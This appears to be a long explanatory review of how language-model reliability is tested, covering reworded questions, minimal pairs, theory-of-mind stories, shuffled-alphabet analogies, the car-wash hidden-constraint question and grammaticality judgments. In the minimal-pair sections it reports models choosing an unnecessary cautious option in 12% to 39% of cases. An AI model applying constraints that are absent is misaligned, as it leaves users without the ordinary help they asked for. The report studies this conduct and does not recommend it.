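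A common remedy is to ask a question several times and take the most frequent answer, which works when the model is usually right. It helps less when errors cluster on particular questions, because the most frequent answer to a question the model usually gets wrong is likely to be wrong too.

Kim, Gu and colleagues found similar clusters in school mathematics. They varied the numbers in word problems, and the three models they name, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, failed systematically on some problems instead of at random. They wanted to measure very high reliability, such as 99.999% accuracy. With randomly chosen questions, a tester would need about 300,000 answers without an error to be reasonably sure that a model is that good. By sampling more from the failure-prone problems, Kim and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed by a factor of up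 to 156.

In Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. Faisal attributes 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Longer reasoning before the answer helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that the written reasoning starts from the model's numerical version of the picture, so it can't recover details missing from that version, such as the position of an arrow. The error counts alone don't confirm this explanation, but they show that the exam's headline scores depend heavily on how well a model perceives images.

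### What the scores leave open

Filtering questions with the calibration panel makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions. This selection effect also distorts other adversarial tests. But the filter was fairly loose. Each seed had 20 chances to produce an error, so a question that every panel model got wrong only 1% of the time would still get through with probability $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The exam therefore probably includes some questions that the panel rarely failed.

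The make-up of the panel could also affect the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on it and OpenAI had one. If new models inherit weak spots from their company's older models, more of the questions will target Google's and Anthropic's weak spots than OpenAI's. That would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. A second set of questions, selected with a different panel, would show whether this matters.

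Small differences between models deserve caution because, with 136 families, a score near 92% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. An error in the answer key would also lower a perfect model's score by 0.7 points for each family affected, a noticeable loss near the top of the scale. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, adds that scores shift with the amount of computation a model spends on each answer, so the ranking can change when companies adjust their settings.

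People do less well on the exam than its name suggests. Faisal reports that four people independently answered each seed question, with an average accuracy of 90.8%. The best models' pass@1 is about seven points higher, even though the selection favoured people. A question was kept only if it had tripped up a model and at least three of the four people got it right.

However, the human score of 90.8% describes single attempts, so it doesn't measure reliability, and the exam's central claim is about 16 answers in a row. Researchers can't repeat the test on people in quite the same way, because a person remembers the question and a model starts each attempt afresh. People's errors may also have different causes. Someone who miscounts mugs through haste can usually count them correctly when asked to recount, but a single-attempt score doesn't show how often that would happen. To compare people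 and models on consistency, researchers would have to give the same people all four versions of each question, perhaps weeks apart, and allow them to check their work.

All the questions take a single turn, so the exam leaves out the longer jobs that companies increasingly give to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a series of actions. In a long job, $p^k$ applies to the steps within a single attempt. If a job has 16 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time and no step can be redone, the whole job succeeds only 72% of the time. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better.

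Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, distinguish success on a single attempt from consistent success on tasks of varying duration. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes ShellBench, a test with emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, in which each agent tried every task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than half of the tasks. ShellBench's tasks are much longer than the questions in Humanity's First Exam and include traps, so the ShellBench result is compatible with the result from that exam.

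### Earlier experiments with reworded questions

Testing models with several versions of one question became prominent in 2024, when three groups used the method to argue that high benchmark scores concealed unreliable reasoning. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, used the shortest question, which gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters one of the brothers has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The group put four pairs of small numbers into this template and asked each version many times.

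GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, almost never gave the right answer when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost always did when she had four brothers and one sister. Each version had 60 trials, so luck can't explain the difference. The pattern held whether the instructions encouraged careful thought or allowed only a bare answer.

Nezhurina and colleagues then used control questions to find out why the models failed. One control gave the same facts about Alice but asked how many girls there were in total. It required the same sum and had the same answer, and the models handled it well. Evidently they could read the sentence, add the numbers and count Alice as a girl. The original question also requires a model to consider the family from the brother's point of view, and the models were unreliable at that step.

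The wrong answers were frequent and consistent. On the versions that were difficult for a model, its most common answer was wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts would not have helped. The models often gave confident explanations for wrong answers, and asking them to check the solution didn't reliably lead them to correct it.

The larger models often reached the right answer through correct steps, and Nezhurina and colleagues say they don't infer a total absence of reasoning, although the paper's full title refers to a "complete reasoning breakdown". The four versions also don't show which feature of the wording caused the failures, because the two on which GPT-4's results differed so sharply have different numbers and also mention brothers and sisters in a different order.

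Later in 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to the school problems in GSM8K. For *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 tests of 100 questions. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied across the 50 tests, by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

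That variation is weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its scores on different sets of 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Chance alone could therefore produce a range of 12 to 15 points. The fall in average scores is better evidence, but it was small for the strongest models, and part of it could be due to models having memorised the original questions.

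The most convincing result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant clauses to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy on problems with such clauses fell by far more than chance would explain, by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

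The subtraction is wrong, and real requests are full of details that don't affect the answer. But looking for a use for a clause in a school problem is arguably reasonable, since such clauses usually matter, and some people would probably make the same mistake.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues asked whether models become dependable on easy questions as they grow. They tested several generations of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and transforming information, with many wordings of each question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the study's human participants as 189 residents of the United States and the United Kingdom, aged 19 to 78. The researchers used people's judgements of difficulty to decide which questions counted as easy.

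Larger models and those with more training to follow instructions answered more questions correctly, but Zhou and colleagues found that they still made errors at every level of difficulty. The newer models were also less likely to decline to answer. They gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that older models had avoided, which is mainly why the article's title calls them "less reliable". Rewording affected the newer models less overall, but it still changed the answers to some questions at every level of difficulty. The researchers later reported the same problems in OpenAI's o1 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

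All of these models are now old. The newest ones tested in *Alice in Wonderland* were o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, early reasoning models whose accuracy still varied strongly between versions of the problem. Humanity's First Exam suggests that the best models of late 2026 are much steadier on short text questions, since nearly three quarters of the remaining errors involve images. This evidence is indirect, and it would be better to rerun the 2024 tests with new templates, because the problems about kiwis and Alice's brother are now so well known that models may have seen them in training.

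*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (March 2026) tested six models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Rewording the questions still reduced accuracy, by 7.0 percentage points on average and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes the loss to the models' familiarity with the published questions, and it found signs that 13.8% of the questions had leaked into training data.

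Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Leaks were most common in science and technology subjects, but accuracy fell most in law and ethics. In those two fields, a slight change of wording can alter which option is best, so some of the rewritten questions may have had different answers from the originals. A test of whether a model ignores irrelevant changes has to use changes that are irrelevant, which is easier to ensure when changing the names in a sum than when rewording a legal problem.

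*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluators stop relying on a single wording, since no single wording is the correct one. Its method treats the wording as a random choice among prompts with the same meaning and estimates statistics over that whole set, such as the average score and the spread of scores. Suppose two models both average 90%, but one scores between 88% and 92% depending on the wording and the other between 75% and 98%. A test with a single prompt could rank either one first, and a user who can't predict how customers will phrase their requests would have good reason to choose the steadier model.

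## Changing a detail so that the right answer changes

A model can pass every test of repetition and rewording and still be brittle. It may have learned to give a certain answer to questions that look a certain way, in which case it will give that answer even after someone changes a detail that makes it wrong. Rewording can't reveal this because it keeps the right answer the same, so a model that never changes its answer looks consistent.

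A minimal pair is two questions that differ in one small detail that reverses the right answer, so it can reveal whether a model ignores that detail. Suppose someone asks whether to walk home from a shop or fetch the van, first with a couch to transport and then with a lamp. A model that ignores the object gives the same advice both times and gets one of the questions wrong. If a benchmark contains only couches, a model that always recommends the van scores 100%. If it contains both versions, the same model scores 50% and gets no pair entirely right.

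A pair is useful only if the two versions differ in a single detail, since otherwise a tester can't tell which difference the model reacted to. People also have to agree that changing the detail reverses the answer. Both conditions matter in the first large dispute of this kind, which was about stories.

### What a character in a story believes

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to keep track of what other people know, want and believe. They usually test it by asking children about someone else's false belief. In the unexpected-contents task, a child learns that a container's label is wrong and predicts what a newcomer will think is inside. In the unexpected-transfer task, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, a second character moves it, and the child predicts where the first character will look for it. In both tasks, the right answer is the one that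 matches the other person's mistaken belief.

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models stories of both kinds. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". The first version of the paper concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-old children.

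Ullman responded within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He used the popcorn story and a transfer story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school. He changed each story in four ways so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the answer that was right for the original story.

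| Change to the story | Probability of the old, now wrong, answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes it | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | 97% |
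| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The failures were less uniform than they appear in the table. Ullman also had GPT-3.5 complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating. For the transparent bag, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had reported the opposite in an earlier draft of the paper, and traced the difference to one extra space in the prompt. On this story, GPT-3.5 was therefore sensitive to an irrelevant space even though it mostly ignored the bag's transparency.

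Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply, even though it got 99% right. This is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3.5 had a general grasp of belief. It doesn't show how often the model would fail on other stories, and *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes the reply that Ullman's alterations covered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks.

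Kosinski revised the tasks in response to his critics so that they included minimal pairs. In the final version, each task has one false-belief story and three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true. In the three true-belief stories about Sam's bag, she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Each of the four stories also appears with popcorn and chocolate swapped, and each of the resulting eight stories has one question about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model had to answer all 16 questions correctly to get credit for the task, so a model that always assumed characters were wrong would get no credit.

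Under these rules, GPT-3.5 solved only 20% of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-old children in earlier research. When the cousin told Sam about the popcorn, GPT-4 completed the story correctly 99.6% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 had failed badly on Ullman's very similar story about a friend.

Kosinski's new stories about Sam don't include a transparent bag, though. In his version Sam opens the bag and looks inside, so the story nearly states what she sees, whereas with a transparent bag the model has to infer it. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story in small steps to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026)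 describes later work in which spelling out such implications removed many of the errors. Some of the failures Ullman found may therefore reflect difficulty with what transparency implies more than difficulty reasoning about beliefs.

The largest comparison with people, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024), compares GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wide range of tests. GPT-4 models matched or outperformed people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did poorly on faux pas, stories in which someone says something awkward without knowing a relevant fact. LLaMA2 outperformed people on these stories, though it did worse on the other tests.

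Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew the fact, and found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory. In the original stories, the speaker never knows, so a model inclined to say that people don't know things would get them right without following the story. The follow-up also showed that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker probably knew but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion. The original scores had overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT-4's, and only questions with a different right answer could show this.

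All of these models are now old. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Ullman's stories had been public for years, so the paper used two newly written stories for each of seven of his alterations. A correct answer with correct reasoning earned one point. On the ten stories that covered five of the alterations, the reasoning models earned between 8.5 and 10 points. Claude earned all ten points with reasoning switched on and seven with it switched off.

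In the other four stories, the returning character could plainly see the object, which was either in a transparent container or on top of a closed one. GPT-5 earned half a point on each of the two stories with transparent containers, and every other score on the four stories was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

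De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find these stories easy because they picture the scene. But the same models did well on the new stories based on Sam's transparent bag, which ought to need a mental picture too. The wording may explain the difference. Ullman's bag story includes the words "you can see what is inside", while readers of his story about transparent boxes have to infer this. The boxes story also keeps the sentence that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take as a hint that he is still mistaken. With only two stories per alteration and an arguable answer key, these zero scores show a weakness worth testing on a few hundred stories, with a group of people answering the same questions.

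The dispute has narrowed since 2023. Recent reasoning models handle most of the changes that GPT-3.5 failed on, and critics now ask for other kinds of evidence. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also fitted poorly with its inferences about what they were thinking. GPT-4o is an older model, however, without the step-by-step training that helped in de Haan's tests. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) calls for more controls of the sort used with animals and small children, for example to rule out learned associations.

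### Letter puzzles in an unfamiliar alphabet

Analogies led to a similar dispute. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and groups of people several kinds of analogy problem, including number grids modelled on a well-known intelligence test, letter strings and short stories. GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of them without special training. The researchers made some letter-string problems harder by adding up to three complications, such as a longer string or a switch from letters to numbers. Both GPT-3 and the people did worse as the complications added up, which made the model's performance look even more like a person's.

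Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded to this result with their shuffled-alphabet experiment, in which people did much better than GPT models. They suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the ordinary alphabet, which it had seen many times, so they moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place and showed the new order with each puzzle. Suppose e and m trade places, so that the alphabet begins a, b, c, d, m, f and later runs k, l, e, n. If abcd becomes abcm, then ijkl should become ijke, because e now follows l. A model that still used the ordinary alphabet would answer ijkm.

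The contrast between people and models comes mainly from simple puzzles of this kind. On more complex ones, both did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet. To check whether the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter came before or after a given one. The models could usually answer.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also test counting, because a model has to find a letter's position in an unfamiliar list and count from there. Language models were known to be bad at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run short programs, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people did. The programs could do the counting, but GPT-4 still had to work out which rule to program, so this result is good evidence that it could find the rule.

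It doesn't fully answer Lewis and Mitchell, however. They compared people with language models, and a language model that runs code is a different system, much as a harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The check on neighbouring letters also suggests that the models could do at least the simplest kind of lookup without a program. Both sides can accept that, without tools, the GPT models of the time did much worse in an altered alphabet than people did. They disagree over whether to blame the models' grasp of analogy or their handling of lists.

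Arithmetic offers a similar example with a clearer rule. In ordinary notation 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9, where each column counts nine times as much as the one to its right, it is 100. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which every model did worse at sums in base 9 than at ordinary ones, although GPT-4's accuracy fell less than the others'. Accuracy would have fallen almost to zero in a model that only remembered sums, and not at all in one that applied the rule perfectly.

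The dispute over letter strings concerns models from before reasoning models were common. Writing out steps might well help a model look up letters in a list.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread quickly, and the company Opper AI put it to 53 models, of which only five answered correctly every time.

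Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, treat the car wash question as one of a large class in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, favours one option, but an unstated requirement, which they call a hidden constraint, rules it out. They also noticed that a model may answer "drive" either because it has inferred that the car must be there or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to such questions. A tester can tell these apart by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash. The car is no longer needed, so a model that had used the constraint should switch to walking.

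Li and colleagues first examined seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them read off the exact probabilities of the words "walk" and "drive". For each distance $d$ they calculated

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model leans towards walking. They did this for 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where nothing stops a person from walking.

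For coffee, the score fell as the distance grew, as it should. For the car wash it should have been negative at every distance. Instead, it followed nearly the same falling curve, only lower:

$$s_{\text{wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta ,$$

where the shift $\delta$ was between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical case. At 10 metres it scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The constraint had some effect, but the odds were still more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

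Six of the seven models leaned towards walking at 100 metres in all six wordings of the car-wash question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B leaned towards driving in all six. Its curve had the usual shape but started low, because the model only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. A small shift was therefore enough to make it favour driving at every distance, and anyone who had asked only about the car wash would have concluded that it understood the problem.

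Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint influences the decision but does not determine it. This is convincing for the six failing models, because their curves are on the wrong side of zero at short distances. The slope alone is weaker evidence, because at ten kilometres there are two good reasons to drive, and a model that fully understood the question could reasonably become more confident as the distance increased. The models also had to lean one way or the other before writing any reasoning, so the curves show their first inclination, which may not be the answer they would give a user.

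With other cues, models often follow the constraint. Five of six models favoured the workable option over a cheaper business that couldn't provide the service, at every price tested. When there was a heavy purchase to carry home, four of six favoured the workable option at every distance tested.

To see how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a stress test of 500 prompts and ran each prompt ten times on 14 models. They divided the constraints into five types. In the car-wash type, which they call presence, an object has to be at the destination. In the others, the method can't do the job, a precondition fails, the business doesn't offer the service, or a step or opening time gets in the way. On the 142 basic questions with a hidden constraint, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but they were right on 61.5% of presence questions, compared with 82% to 93% for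 each of the other types. Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models.

GPT-OSS-120B had favoured driving in every wording of the car-wash question, yet it answered only 31.7% of the presence questions correctly, one of the two lowest scores. Its success on the famous example was a poor guide to its performance on similar errands. A stronger cue also lowered average accuracy, from 84.3% with a weak cue to 70.0% with a strong one, on the 19 scenarios that were written with three cue strengths.

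The stress test also included versions without the constraint, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on them. This suggests that some of the right answers came from a tendency to choose the cautious option. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and only four of 100 pairs checked were close enough to count as minimal pairs. A model could have reacted to any of the other changes in wording.

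### One hundred minimal pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter test, CORE-100, in which the two versions of each question differ by a short edit, such as "couch" to "lamp". They started with 141 scenarios. For each version, five of 22 trained raters chose the better option, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five raters agreed on each version and two other checkers found that only the intended fact had changed, which left 100 scenarios. Ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options.

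Let $p_A$ be the share of answers that respect the constraint when it applies, such as fetching the van for the couch. Let $p_R$ be the share that choose the same option after the constraint has been removed, such as fetching the van for the lamp. The selectivity of a model is

$$S = p_A - p_R ,$$

and its paired accuracy, the average accuracy over the two versions, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p_A + (1-p_R)\bigr) = \frac{1+S}{2} .$$

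A model that always tracks the constraint has $S = 1$ and a paired accuracy of 1, while one that ignores it has $S = 0$ and a paired accuracy of one half, whichever option it prefers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had $p_A = 0.92$ and $p_R = 0.31$, so its selectivity was 0.61 and its paired accuracy was $1.61/2$, or 0.805. Its accuracy would have been 92% on a benchmark with only the couch version.

The ordinary score $p_A$ exceeds the paired accuracy by

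$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(p_R - (1-p_A)\bigr),$$

which is half the difference between the two error rates. The ordinary score therefore flatters a model that applies constraints where there are none more often than it misses real ones. All ten models did this. They chose the cautious option without need in 12% to 39% of cases, while the five best at noticing real constraints missed at most 4% of them.

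| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

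Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on the ordinary score, with no errors, but fourth on paired accuracy. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious option in both versions. DeepSeek R1 moves from fifth place to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has a slightly higher selectivity than the human raters, 0.876 against 0.867. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the human figure overstates the selectivity of people in general because the raters' own answers decided which scenarios stayed in the test. At least four of five raters had to agree on each version, so their $p_A$ could not fall below 0.8, their $p_R$ could not rise above 0.2, and their selectivity had to be at least 0.6. A new group of people would probably disagree with the answer key more often, which would make the models look better by comparison.

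Selectivity also gives both kinds of error the same weight, though a user might not. Someone who fetches a van for a lamp wastes a little time, while someone who walks to the car wash has to go home again for the car. GPT-5.4's tendency to recommend the cautious option could therefore be fairly harmless in practice. Equal weights are still right for testing whether a model uses the detail that matters, because always preferring caution then doesn't raise the score.

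The original weakness remains in these results. On presence questions, the ten models respected the constraint 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more on the other types. When the errand was to have a car fitted with new tyres across the street, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the presence questions, so not all language models have this weakness. The tests date from July 2026 and don't include models such as GPT-6 Astra.

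Some models improved a lot when the question stated the constraint, for example by adding that the couch was too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout scored 16 percentage points higher with this addition than with an equally long but irrelevant one about the couch's fabric. Models that rarely missed a constraint gained little. Models also did better on the transparent bag stories when the text spelled out what a person could see. In both cases, the models could use the fact when the text stated it but often failed to supply it themselves.

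Automatic grading can also distort such tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of answers. The grading instructions described the hidden constraint even for questions from which it had been removed, and GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. When the instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, its grades matched the true results on all 480 answers.

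### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Users soon looked for instructions that would make a model take the car into account. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recommended walking in all 20 trials of the plain question. When told to use the STAR method, a job interview format in which a candidate describes the situation, task, action and result, the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. Telling it that the user's car was parked in the driveway produced that answer in only 6 of 20. With a prompt that combined STAR and several kinds of background information, the model answered correctly in all 20.

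The answers suggest that STAR helped by getting the model to write down that the car had to be at the car wash, a requirement it could then use in later steps. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car there, while in the three failures it had written about getting the person there.

The improvement was fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same instructions into the much longer prompt of a real interview-coaching product and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in six with another. Jo attributes this to other instructions in the long prompt, which encouraged the model to give its answer first. In one case it began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

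With the short STAR prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. Jo didn't test this model on the plain question, so it isn't clear how much of that success was due to STAR. Neither study included an errand for which walking was the right answer, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for everything would have scored just as well.

Li and colleagues tested three prompt instructions on four models, using both versions of their questions. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal down into steps or resources. Of the 12 combinations, only breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.041. Six of the 12 estimates were negative.

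A score on only one version of a question can mislead. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions barely changed its accuracy on questions with a constraint, but it made the model apply absent constraints about 5 percentage points more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.044. The same instruction had looked like a clear success on the 500-prompt stress test, where the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. That gain came from questions both with and without a constraint, so extra caution can't explain it. A ten-out-of-ten score also rises when a model becomes more consistent, and the two tests differ in format and grading. Li and colleagues don't claim to know which difference explains the conflicting results.

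A fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most important resource or place in the question was missing and to consider whether their answer would still work, did more harm. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with a constraint hardly changed, but it applied constraints that were absent about 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

These results don't refute Jo's first study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on one question, while the four models in the prompting experiment already met 87% to 100% of the constraints and had little room to improve. STAR may really have led the model to account for the car. Testing this would require giving the model the same instructions and asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to get a gift card.

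## Does a failure show that the ability is missing?

A model that recommends walking to a car wash has made one mistake. Critics often conclude something larger from mistakes like this, namely that the model lacks the ability the question was meant to test. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Whoever has an ability answers simple questions that call on it correctly and steadily.
2. The model doesn't answer such questions correctly and steadily.
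3. So the model lacks the ability.

People who are impressed by a high score often argue in the opposite direction:

1. When people pass this test, it shows that they have the ability.
2. The model passes the test.
3. So the model has the ability.

The argument from failure is logically valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The argument from success has a first premise about people and a conclusion about a model, so it also needs the assumption that the test shows the same thing in both.

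The first premise of the argument from failure, as stated, is false for people. A fluent speaker of English may say "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because a plural noun comes just before the verb. Nobody concludes that the speaker doesn't know how English verbs work. Since the 1960s, linguists who follow Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and tiredness.

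A weaker premise is more plausible: whoever has an ability usually answers correctly unless something interferes. A failure is then evidence against the ability, and its strength depends on how likely interference is. If $A$ means that the model has the ability and $F$ means that it fails a question, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(\text{not }A\mid F)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(F\mid \text{not }A)} .$$

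Suppose a model without the ability guesses on a yes/no question and fails half the time. If a model with the ability fails only 2% of the time, one failure divides the odds that the model has it by 25. If the question is so confusing that even a model with the ability fails 40% of the time, one failure divides the odds by only 1.25. The same reasoning applies to a success, which is weak evidence if a model without the ability could easily have passed. Repeated failures strengthen the evidence only if they have separate causes, so ten failures on questions with the same misleading wording may be little better evidence than one.

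### Judging whether a sentence is grammatical

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) argued explicitly that a model's failures show it lacks the ability. An adult who knows English says "I ate an apple" and reliably recognises "I eated an apple" as wrong. They argued that if a model has learned the same rule, its judgments should be correct and shouldn't change when someone repeats the question.

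They wrote or collected 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight features of English grammar. They asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence. The models were davinci2 and davinci3, both versions of GPT-3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, with each person judging those for one feature.

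The models were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, while people did well on both grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Almost three quarters of the models' answers were "yes". Half the sentences were grammatical, so each model's accuracy and share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate how often it accepted each kind.

| | Accuracy | Accepted grammatical sentences | Accepted ungrammatical sentences | Difference |
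|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 69% | 51% | 18 points |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 82% | 68% | 14 points |

The difference in the last column is the same measure as selectivity in the car-wash tests. Davinci3 scores well on grammatical sentences only because it answered yes to nearly everything.

The bias towards "yes" hid only a little ability. Psychologists often treat a yes/no judgment as a comparison between an inner score and a threshold, and a bias as a badly placed threshold. Under the simplest version of that model, the best threshold would raise davinci3 to about 63% accuracy and leave the other two models at about 59%.

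The models also wavered between yes and no on the same sentence. Dentella and colleagues found this especially revealing, because a model doesn't get tired or distracted. But they used the default settings, which normally include random sampling, so a model that gives "yes" a steady probability of 60% will still change its answer between attempts. Sampling doesn't explain the errors, though, because the share of yes-answers rose to 85% when the researchers counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence.

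The study treated people's mistakes more generously than the models' mistakes. It excluded 14 participants who had misjudged at least one control sentence, such as "Red is new door the". This is normal and reasonable practice, because an English speaker who accepts that sentence is almost certainly not paying attention. But the study therefore attributed some human failures to performance and left them out, while it counted every failure by a model as evidence about competence.

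### The reply from sentence probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar. The model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means, and people can speak a language well without being able to discuss its rules. So the researchers compared probabilities, which a language model calculates anyway. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

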